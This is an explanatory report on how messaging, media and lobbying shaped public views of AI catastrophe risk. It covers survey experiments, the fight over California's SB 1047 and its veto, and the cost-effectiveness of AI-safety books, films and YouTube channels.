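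The tone of a message can also affect which policies people support. In a study of 1,200 Americans, a frightening message about existential risk raised people's estimate of the danger most, but a hopeful message produced the greatest support for regulation, partly because it persuaded people that regulation would work. The frightening message had its clearest policy effect on support for a six-month pause. Campaigns for a moratorium and campaigns for safety standards might therefore do best with different messages.

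### Real news items in 2022 and 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, tested which existing articles and videos by news outlets and YouTubers raised awareness of AI risk. Its *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants listed the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would do it. They then read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and answered the same questions again.

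The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Between 26% and 64% of participants moved AI up their list of threats or added it, depending on the item. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

In April 2023, just after the pause letter, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time, which called for AI development to be shut down, raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. Participants' concern, rated from 0 to 10, rose by 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN, 0.9 after a Fox News article and 0.7 after a Fox News video.

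The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with fewer than two-thirds for Fox. But the items also differed in length, speaker and subject. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while in the CNN item the AI researcher Stuart Russell argued for a pause. In the environmental experiment, changing only the messenger, from a scientist to a journalist, made little difference.

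With only fifty people, the margin of error is also large, at about 14 percentage points either way if half of them become more aware of a risk. The Observatory's ranking of individual items is therefore mostly noise. The pooled increase is more reliable because it draws on hundreds of people.

The main weakness is the before-and-after design, which more participants wouldn't have fixed. People who give a number, watch a video about human extinction and then see the same question again can easily guess what the researchers hope for. Some will raise their answer to be agreeable, or because it seems rude to have learned nothing. There was no comparison group that watched something else, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 13.5% to 20.3% came from this. The Observatory also classed each person as either more aware or unaffected, so it counted those who moved AI down their list as unaffected.

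Before they saw any videos, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 named AI as a possible cause of extinction, as did 12.3% in April 2023. The Observatory reported this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%, or about 20 people in samples of this size. Still, participants named AI without being prompted. The increase came after the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter but before the extinction statement. About seven-eighths of the April group still named pandemics, climate change or something else.

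### Written arguments and a control about music

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, tested the arguments themselves, without attaching them to a famous speaker or a news brand. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or leave it largely powerless, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave their estimate again.

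The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. After reading, 20% of participants gave a higher estimate, 15% gave a lower one and 65% gave the same one. Under the Observatory's counting rule, 20% of participants would count as having become more aware.

In the first, much smaller round, each argument came with counterarguments listed beneath it. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Forty people are too few to measure the size of the effect, but a gap of 21 to 7 is unlikely to be chance. The result matters for every other test described here, because in almost all of them people read only one side.

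One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, and two genuine arguments did worse at raising their estimates of doom. Some participants were clearly not reading closely, and others may have responded to how the argument was introduced rather than to its content.

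The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is a bad sign for open letters, since they depend on their signatories' standing. A plausible explanation, offered by a reader of the post, is that the argument included an expert estimate of around 5% for the chance of extinction, while participants had started from an average of 24%, so deferring to the experts would have lowered the average estimate. If so, a letter that gives no number may alarm people more than one that quotes a survey of researchers.

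Even the starting figure of 24% is unreliable. The median was 11%, and people gave much lower answers when they chose from buttons marked with ranges than when they used a slider or typed a number. The differences between formats are much larger than a change of 1.3 points. AI Impacts called its survey casual and did not check it carefully for errors.

### Jobs and children against extinction

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public action on AI risk, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues report that each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. Respondents chose the message most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative, and the one least likely to.

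Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth out of six.

This method only ranks the messages, so jobs could have come first even if none of the 18 had moved people. It also relies on people predicting what would move them, and the foundation's own focus groups give a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

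"Existential risk" in this test also covers less than catastrophic risk does. Weapons of mass destruction were a separate theme, which appealed modestly overall and most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A warning that AI could help someone build a biological weapon may therefore be better received than one about machines taking over, though both describe a possible catastrophe. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single badly written one could lower the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a line about AI as a therapist significantly lowered the average.

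Trippenbach and colleagues explain why the extinction message did poorly partly with the theory that reminders of death make people defensive, so that they dismiss the message, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Other experiments count against the strong version of the theory, since readers of the Zurich headlines and of the frightening messages about AI became more concerned on average. People can accept that a danger is real and still not sign a petition about it.

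The foundation's staff had an interest in the result because they had a strategy to defend. But they also want action on extinction risk, which worries them most, and hope that laws prompted by harm to children will help prevent catastrophes too. They gained nothing by making extinction risk look unpersuasive.

### The sizes side by side

The tests used different scales, so the last column of the table gives each average change as a percentage of its scale's range. For example, a rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7% of the four-point range.

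| Test | People | What they saw | What they rated | Average change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, February 2024 | 3,000 | Extinction headlines | AI's capability to cause catastrophe, 1–5 | +0.28 | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | 4,800 | Extinction headlines | The same, 1–5 | +0.25 | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, June 2024 | 4,800 | Extinction headlines | The same, 1–10 | +0.31 | 3% |
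| Mock articles, May 2024 | 3,165 | Negative article | Support for developing AI, 1–7 | −0.67 | 11% |
| Mock articles, May 2024 | 3,165 | Positive article | Support for developing AI, 1–7 | +0.24 | 4% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first round | 500 | One news item | Chance of extinction from AI, 0–100% | +6.8 points | 7% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 | One news item | Concern, 0–10 | +0.7 to +1.5 | 7–15% |
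| AI Impacts, main poll | 500 | One argument | Chance of extinction or loss of power, 0–100% | +1.3 points | 1% |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, October 2025 | 1,063 | 18 short messages | Which would make them act | Extinction last of six themes | None |

Participant counts are totals for each test, including control groups. Differences of a few percentage points in the last column mean little, because Hoes and Gilardi got 6% and 3% for the same question in the same experiment by changing the scale. The largest changes came from the Observatory, which had no control group, and from a full article about everyday harms. In the controlled experiments on extinction headlines, the effect was 3–7% of the scale.

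### One reading and months of coverage

These tests probably make the effects look larger than they would be in ordinary life. The researchers in the mock-article experiment removed participants who skimmed, and participants gave all their answers in the same sitting. The Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect persists, but it did not follow up with its own participants.

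The lack of opposing views may matter even more. People who read about AI in the news also see doubts about the risk, sometimes in the same article. The New York Times, for example, reported the extinction statement alongside sceptics' objections. AI Impacts' small first round suggests that a few lines of rebuttal may turn a slight increase in worry into a decrease.

The experiments could also understate the effects of coverage, because by 2024 nobody in a control group was new to the subject. Participants had lived through the letters, the Senate hearings and more than a year of stories about ChatGPT, and most had probably heard that AI might kill everyone. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines. If the coverage of 2023 had already persuaded everyone who could be persuaded, an experiment in 2024 would find almost no effect.

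A five-minute survey also leaves out some of what happens over months of coverage. People can hear a warning from a friend or a politician they vote for, or alongside news of an actual accident. Coverage may also make AI more salient without changing beliefs about it, and ratings of capability or likelihood would not measure that.

Surveys of people's ordinary news habits avoid the artificial setting of experiments but lack random assignment. In *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 American adults and found that those who got more information about AI from the media supported the technology more. Perhaps most coverage is favourable enough to win people over, but people who already like AI also read more about it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects.

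Tracking opinion over a long period helps show when it changes. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes an automated system that asks American adults every day whether they support further development of AI. By the end of May 2026, it had produced 766 daily estimates from about 8,550 respondents. With only about 11 respondents a day, or 340 a month, the monthly margin of error is around five percentage points. A news event that shifted national opinion by two points would not show up in a single month's figures.

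## The campaign over California's SB 1047 in 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Investors, AI companies, famous scientists and members of Congress argued over the bill in public until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. A fight over one state bill is too small to show up in a national survey, but this one left drafts, letters, votes and the governor's written decision, so researchers can compare what people said in public with what happened.

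### What the bill required

The bill covered only models larger than any then on the market. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) put that computing threshold at roughly ten times the computing power of any existing model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, took on the same duties as the developer if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

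SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that would kill many people or do at least $500 million of damage.

The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before releasing the model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, and would have been barred from releasing it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed an annual statement to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which is $10 million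 if that computing power cost $100 million, and up to 30% for later violations. These penalties would have applied only if a violation had harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener and the Assembly committee amended the bill several times. The biggest set of amendments came on 15 August, and Calvin listed them for one of the groups that sponsored the bill in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

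| Provision | Earlier versions | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| New models covered | Computing power alone | Computing power and a cost above $100 million |
| Fine-tuned models covered | Computing power alone | Computing power and a cost above $10 million |
| False statements to the state | Perjury, a crime | No new criminal liability |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
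| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | A board within an existing agency |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Outside audits | Optional, then compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |

Most of these changes favoured the companies, though the audits became stricter.

### Who spoke, and what they had at stake

Investors led the public opposition. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener in an open letter that it held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. It also argued against the bill on its own podcast. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the firm launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, organised a letter from start-up founders. OpenAI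 and Meta also opposed the bill, which would have regulated them directly. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the matter. Meta had a further reason for concern because it lets anyone download its Llama models and cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was the bill's best-known academic opponent. She argued in an August article for Fortune that it would hurt "budding coders and entrepreneurs" and that its shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up, World Labs, though she may well have held this view without the investment, since university researchers rely on open models. Even Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which disputes her account of who the bill covered, introduces her only as a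 renowned Stanford expert and does not mention the investment.

According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then approvingly cited Li and a group of other members of Congress when she came out against the bill. OpenAI later cited Pelosi and those members in its letter. Someone who counted these as separate authorities may have been hearing much the same argument several times.

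On the other side, three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped to write and promote it: the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy by then, according to Pirate Wires. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the bill. Hinton no longer worked at Google and Bengio led a university institute in Montreal, so neither had an obvious way to profit from it. Elon Musk, another supporter, had a commercial interest. His company xAI competed with OpenAI, and a law that slowed the leading companies could have helped xAI catch up, though it would have had to obey the same rules once it trained a large enough model.

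The sharpest accusation of self-interest was against Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which Fortune (2024) said developed tools to audit the risks of AI models. In July, the day after Gray Swan announced its launch, Pirate Wires pointed out that he might profit from a bill his organisation had sponsored. Hendrycks replied on X that he would sell his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Gray Swan said he was giving up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance" of a conflict, and that the company would never be a compliance auditing company. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which sided with the bill's supporters, valued the stake at about $20 million.

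The critics were right to raise Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan, because the company could have sold its tools to firms facing an audit. However, audits were optional until the Assembly committee made them compulsory in June, and the center had also backed the earlier drafts, which offered Gray Swan much less. Selling the stake removed the incentive for the rest of the campaign. Hendrycks also advised Musk's xAI for a salary of $1 a year and no equity, according to TIME.

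Some of the newsletters that followed the dispute most closely had ties to venture capital or effective altruism. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, was an executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, and Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer, had been head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### The claim that developers could go to jail

Until August, the bill required developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they had complied. On a web page based on its podcast, Andreessen Horowitz warned that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new regulator could land a developer in jail. This was roughly correct, but only if the developer did so deliberately.

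In a June letter, Y Combinator claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", without mentioning that the jail penalty was for lying. On 21 June, Politico's *'Little Tech' brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) attributed the claim to the start-ups and explained that it rested on the perjury clause. Two days later, Geek News Central (2024) quoted the passage from the letter.

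Wiener (2024) answered on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He called the claim "categorically false" because perjury requires a person to make a statement they know to be untrue, so "good faith mistakes are not perjury." Andreessen Horowitz conceded in August that he was "generally correct" about purposeful conduct. But the firm argued that officers would have to decide which unlikely disasters to list, and might face charges if they left one out.

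One opponent had made a better version of this argument in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Perjury makes sense for statements about the past, he said, but the bill asked developers to swear to a prediction about a general-purpose technology. A developer who guessed wrong would not have committed perjury, but might still have feared a prosecutor who thought the guess was dishonest. Brookings acknowledged that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the clause, but noted that perjury charges are rare and convictions even rarer. It called Y Combinator's claim a misrepresentation.

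On 13 August, Pirate Wires (2024) listed "criminal penalties" among the critics' objections. This was accurate until Wiener removed the perjury clause two days later. By the time the legislature voted, the bill contained only civil penalties, although existing state law on false documents still applied to the annual statements.

### The claim that start-ups would be covered

The claim about start-ups was also more plausible in the bill's early drafts. The first definition of a covered model depended only on computing power, which gets cheaper every year, so a small company might eventually have trained a covered model. Wiener added the $100 million minimum partly to exempt start-ups, and by July he was saying that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups".

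Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI start-ups, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million. This showed that Wiener's phrase was oversimplified, because the bill would have covered a start-up that trained a large enough model. But a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing power for one model. Training the model would also have had to take more than 10²⁶ operations, and no publicly released model had passed that threshold.

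The firm's second argument was that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". The bill had no minimum cost for fine-tuning at the time, but it covered only fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10²⁵ cost about $30 million, which few small companies could spend on adapting somebody else's model. The $10 million minimum added in August would not have exempted anyone else until prices fell by two-thirds.

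Andreessen Horowitz also counted at least three existing models above the fine-tuning threshold, probably including GPT-4, and predicted that the number covered would triple within a year. The firm misread the bill, because that lower threshold applied only to models made by fine-tuning a covered model. None of the models on its list was covered, since they had all been trained from scratch with less than 10²⁶ operations.

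The bill could still have affected start-ups indirectly, because many build their products on models that larger companies give away. If Meta had stopped releasing its most capable models for fear of a lawsuit, those start-ups would have lost a source of free models. Brookings accepted that the bill would make it harder to release dangerous models openly, unless existing liability law already did so. This indirect effect was the opponents' strongest argument about start-ups, but it is harder to explain briefly on a website than the claim that the bill would regulate them.

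### Two sponsors, two results

In July, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants more regulation of AI, surveyed 1,000 Californians and found that 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it (AIPI, *SB 1047 Survey*, 2024). In August, the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters and found 28% in favour and 46% against (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). Rosenblatt's memo does not name a client, but The American Prospect reported that the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, was promoting the result just before the final votes.

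After critics complained about its earlier polls, AIPI wrote another in September with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who opposed the bill. AIPI published the wording and the result in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August | AIPI and Ball, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Require safety tests; make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions" | Create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed"; fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars | Require safety protocols, audits and certification; create a state board; allow civil suits by the attorney general |
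| Arguments for | AI may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | AI may help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Arguments against | Fearmongering and red tape; companies would leave; small and open-source developers would suffer | Companies might leave, "taking investment and jobs away from California" | Harm to open-source AI would concentrate power in the industry |
| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
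| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |
| Neutral or unsure | 22% | 26% | 13% (remainder) |

The Chamber's question did not mention safety or any reason to support the law. People who knew nothing else about SB 1047 would have thought it was a plan for bureaucrats to fine small businesses. The previous question also included the claim that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years, an extraordinary figure for a state with about 18 million jobs.

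AIPI's questions gave both sides but were not neutral. The July question described the bill using the words "catastrophic harm" and "appropriate precautions" before it gave any arguments, and few people will say they are against precautions. Although Ball had helped to write it, the September question left out what was probably the opponents' most popular argument, that companies and jobs would leave. The July question included that argument, however, and the bill still led by 39 points. The result seems to have depended more on whether respondents learned what the bill was for.

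That 39-point lead and the Chamber's 18-point deficit are 57 points apart. Wording probably explains most of the difference, but the polls also sampled different groups a month apart. Only a randomised experiment could isolate the effect of wording.

A few sentences could matter this much because many people had no firm opinion on the bill. When AIPI asked in July how legislators should vote, 38% weren't sure. The issue also wasn't very salient. When asked how a legislator's support for the bill would affect their vote, 47% said it would make no difference, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that legislator, and 16% said less likely.

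The September poll also suggests that elite cues affected support for the bill. AIPI listed prominent people and groups on each side, with their arguments, and asked respondents whom they agreed with. The bill's supporters led by only 48% to 33%. The share on the bill's side was 18 points lower than in the first question among Democrats and 6 points lower among Republicans. The listed opponents included Pelosi and San Francisco's Democratic mayor, London Breed, and the listed supporters included Musk. The two questions also used different arguments, so the names may not explain the whole difference.

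### Why Newsom vetoed it

The Los Angeles Times, whose editorial page had backed the bill, headlined its news report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The headline is accurate, and it suggests to readers that Silicon Valley got its way.

Newsom gave other reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized the bill for applying strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the system in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

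Neither disputed claim appears in Newsom's veto message. He did not mention jail, and his complaint that the bill ignored small models is nearly the opposite of the claim that it would burden start-ups. He did warn about curtailing innovation, as the opponents had, but a governor of California would know that the technology industry matters to the state without being told by a venture capital firm.

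The campaign also does not seem to have turned the public or the legislature against the bill. All of AIPI's polls found clear support. The state Senate had passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and in August, after two months of claims about jail and start-ups, the first count in the Assembly was 41 to 9 in favor.

The campaign had a clearer effect on the bill's text. Wiener removed the perjury clause and the new regulator and added the $10 million minimum after opponents attacked the bill on those points. Brookings concluded that some of the opposition the amendments were meant to satisfy came from misconceptions. Through lobbying rather than a public campaign, Anthropic won the change that limited penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. Brookings considered this the most significant amendment and thought it greatly weakened the bill.

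Public opposition from other Democrats may also have made the veto easier. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had written to Wiener in August opposing the bill, and Pelosi was also against it, so Newsom could reject it without seeming to side with Republicans. On the day of the veto he named Li to a panel that would advise on AI risks, according to California Compute. He evidently valued her judgement, but he may have done so long before her article. Companies' private communications with his office have not been released, and neither the companies' letters nor his veto message can show how much those communications influenced him.

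### SB 53 and SB 813

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, is a partial test of his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. He signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Like SB 1047, it uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If his main objection to SB 1047 had been that it ignored smaller models, he should have objected to SB 53 as well.

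The two bills differ much more in what they require. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not require outside audits or a shutdown capability, or make developers liable for the harm their models cause. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) recorded that late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to Newsom than the size threshold did. He may have reached that view through lobbying or on the merits. He also had more information by 2025, since Li's panel had recommended greater transparency and Congress had still not passed a law.

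SB 53 met milder opposition than SB 1047. Anthropic supported it, and the Chamber of Commerce was willing to drop its opposition if legislators amended it. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* reports that OpenAI again asked for federal standards instead. Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might unconstitutionally restrict trade between states, an argument it had made against SB 1047.

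Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. The version that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in lawsuits over harm.

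## Books, films and videos that warn of AI catastrophe

News reports on the open letters and SB 1047 gave readers a few paragraphs about AI catastrophe. In 2025 and 2026, an online scenario, a popular book, a cinema documentary and a group of YouTube channels covered the subject at much greater length. People seldom read a book or watch a film by chance, so these works attract an audience that is already interested.

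### A scenario, a book and a film

*AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, describes how AI companies might automate their own research and soon build machines far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that depends on donations. Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, introduced him on the podcast *Interesting Times* as "herald of the apocalypse". Douthat told listeners that the forecast ended either in a strange utopia or with a machine god threatening to kill everyone.

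Donors also helped to promote the scenario. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, long funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, made a YouTube video about it for its channel AI in Context. The video cost about $126,000, of which about $75,000 was staff time, according to Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to choose the goals of a superintelligent AI, that such a system would take the resources people need to live, and that all countries must therefore stop building more general and capable AI. Little, Brown and Company, a commercial publisher, released the book on 16 September 2025. Campaigners helped to promote it. The Center for AI Safety offered readers a summary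 and its newsletter on a web page called *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters*.

The book reached seventh place on the New York Times list for print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. One commenter noted that the book had few Amazon reviews and asked what a place on the list meant. The ranking meant that the book had outsold most other nonfiction that week, but it does not show how many copies were sold.

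Reviewers disagreed more about the book's argument than its writing. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, found the authors' claims credible and hoped they were wrong. Jacob Aron of New Scientist called the book extremely readable but fatally flawed, and wanted the effort to go into real problems such as climate change. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the authors were earnest but had no scientific case. Some critics came from the authors' own side. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, thought the situation much less worrying than the book claimed. In Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Clara Collier found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work.

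*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is less one-sided. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and asks what kind of world his child will live in. He interviews Yudkowsky, but also Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. Its Hollywood distributor, Focus Features, advertised it as being about "the most urgent challenge facing humanity today". Roher was more cautious, telling IndieWire, "Don't listen to people who make bold proclamations." Turner quotes the remark in *The AI Doc*, a short piece for Air Mail.

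*The AI Doc* opened in 786 American cinemas on 27 March 2026 and took $646,020 in its first weekend, or about $820 per cinema. It took about $1.27 million in total, according to The Numbers. If tickets cost $12 on average, roughly 106,000 people saw it in cinemas. Of the 57 reviews counted on the film's Apple TV page, 49 were positive, but a critic can recommend a documentary about AI risk without accepting that the risk is large.

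### What JD Vance said about *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027* within weeks of its publication. He mentioned it to Douthat in an interview published on 21 May 2025 and recorded in Rome, where both men were attending Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, according to Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced Vance's remarks about AI in *AI #117*.

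Vance said he worried that teenagers would prefer chatbots to other people, that bank accounts might stop being secure, and that AI could disrupt communications in space. He then told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," and added that he had not listened to the podcast.

Vance did not say that the scenario had changed his mind, and his worries were different from the scenario's main warning, that people could lose control of AI. Douthat raised that subject, asking whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," Vance replied. He asked whether China would pause too, and feared that if it didn't, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

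People who wanted *AI 2027* to influence governments disagreed about this answer. Some thought the scenario had failed, because Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose to China. Others were encouraged that he had not rejected the idea outright. Mowshowitz took the answer as an opening negotiating position and thought Vance might accept a pause if China joined.

The interview is good evidence that the scenario reached someone with power over AI policy, but weak evidence that it influenced him. Vance could have given the same answer without reading it, since American officials had for years treated technology as a contest with China. To detect an influence, one would need to know what he thought before April 2025 about a pause.

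### Who pays for the YouTube channels

Chen helps run Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, including videos about AI risk. Abramovitch helps decide where some of its money goes. In September 2025 they estimated how much several channels had spent. The totals include the value of creators' own time, because Abramovitch did not want unpaid work to make a channel look cheap.

| Channel | Estimated cost | Known sources of money or work |
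|---|---|---|
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, other grants |
| Robert Miles | $1 million over ten years | About $300,000 over three years from the Long-Term Future Fund |
| Cognitive Revolution | $750,000 over two years | $500,000 in revenue, mainly from sponsors and YouTube |
| AI Species | $200,000 | $100,000 spent by its creator, Drew Spartz, plus a year of his time |
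| AI in Context | $126,000 for one video | 80,000 Hours |

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business before the business collapsed. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from supporters of effective altruism. Open Philanthropy also funded both organisations behind the open letters, so a viewer who hears the same warning in a cartoon and from a research centre may be hearing it from two groups with the same funder.

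### How many minutes a dollar buys

Chen and Abramovitch wanted donors to be able to compare AI-safety videos as they compare health charities. They counted the minutes people spent watching each channel, adjusted them for quality, and divided the result by the channel's cost. Abramovitch's formula for the adjusted minutes is:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

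Where creators did not supply their own figures, Abramovitch assumed the average viewer watched 33% of a video. The audience weight is 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher for someone with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their career. He suggested it could reach a billion for a video watched only by the US president. The fidelity weight measures how well a video gets an important point across, with the average Robert Miles video set at 1. The message weight is 1 for exactly what the donor wants people to hear and falls to −1 for the opposite.

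In the calculation for Miles's channel, for example, Abramovitch estimated that people had watched 31.6 million minutes of video, and gave the audience a weight of 12 and the other two factors a weight of 1.

31,600,000 × 12 × 1 × 1 ÷ $1,000,000 = 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

All three main numbers are uncertain. The figure for minutes depends on the 33% assumption. The cost figure is an extrapolation from three years of known grants to ten years of work. The audience weight rests partly on an informal survey of about 50 people, most of whom Abramovitch met at social events and a shared workspace in San Francisco. He asked them to name AI-safety YouTubers, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos.

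Chen and Abramovitch concluded that good channels deliver 150–300 adjusted minutes per dollar. They estimated that a dollar spent promoting existing videos on YouTube buys about 8 minutes, and a dollar spent on a Super Bowl advertisement buys 8, or 24 after adjusting for its mostly American audience. Miles's channel gets only 31.6 minutes per dollar without its audience weight, so most of its advantage over advertising comes from Abramovitch's judgement that its viewers matter more.

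The audience weights are also inconsistent. Abramovitch wrote that income would be a decent guide to an audience's weight, in the discussion under *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the same estimate posted to another forum. The average American would then score 7, but he and Chen had given Super Bowl viewers only 3.

Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short videos about AI risk and had filmed a documentary about SB 1047, disputed the estimate's figures for his work. It had given his TikTok account 18 viewing minutes per dollar before quality adjustments. Trazzi calculated 160, even using Abramovitch's higher figure for his costs. Abramovitch had asked him for viewing minutes, received only the number of views, and guessed the minutes. Abramovitch also gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined quality weight of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7.

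Manifund had an interest in the result because it was considering a programme to train video creators. Mox, a San Francisco workspace linked to Manifund, later advertised a paid three-month fellowship for 20 people. It called the fellowship "an opportunity for attention arbitrage", arguing that each dollar bought about 120 minutes of viewing.

### Minutes watched and minds changed

The formula does not measure what viewers believe. Someone who already fears AI and watches every video to the end adds more minutes than a sceptic who changes their mind after five minutes and closes the page. The message weight does not correct for this, because it measures only how closely the video matches the donor's views.

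Even the audience weight has little to do with public opinion. Abramovitch explained that it meant "the people we care most about reaching", especially those who might do technical research on AI safety. A channel could score very well by recruiting a few researchers, even if it had no influence on elections.

By Trazzi's figures, only 15.5% of the roughly 1.4 million views of his most popular TikTok video lasted to the end. The video gained his account about 11,000 followers, equal to less than 1% of views, and following an account is only a sign of interest.

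80,000 Hours has struggled with the same problem. It guessed that an hour of watching its videos was worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour of reading its website. Two people who agreed on how long viewers had watched the $126,000 video could therefore reasonably disagree by a factor of 100 about what it achieved.

### A book talk at Harvard

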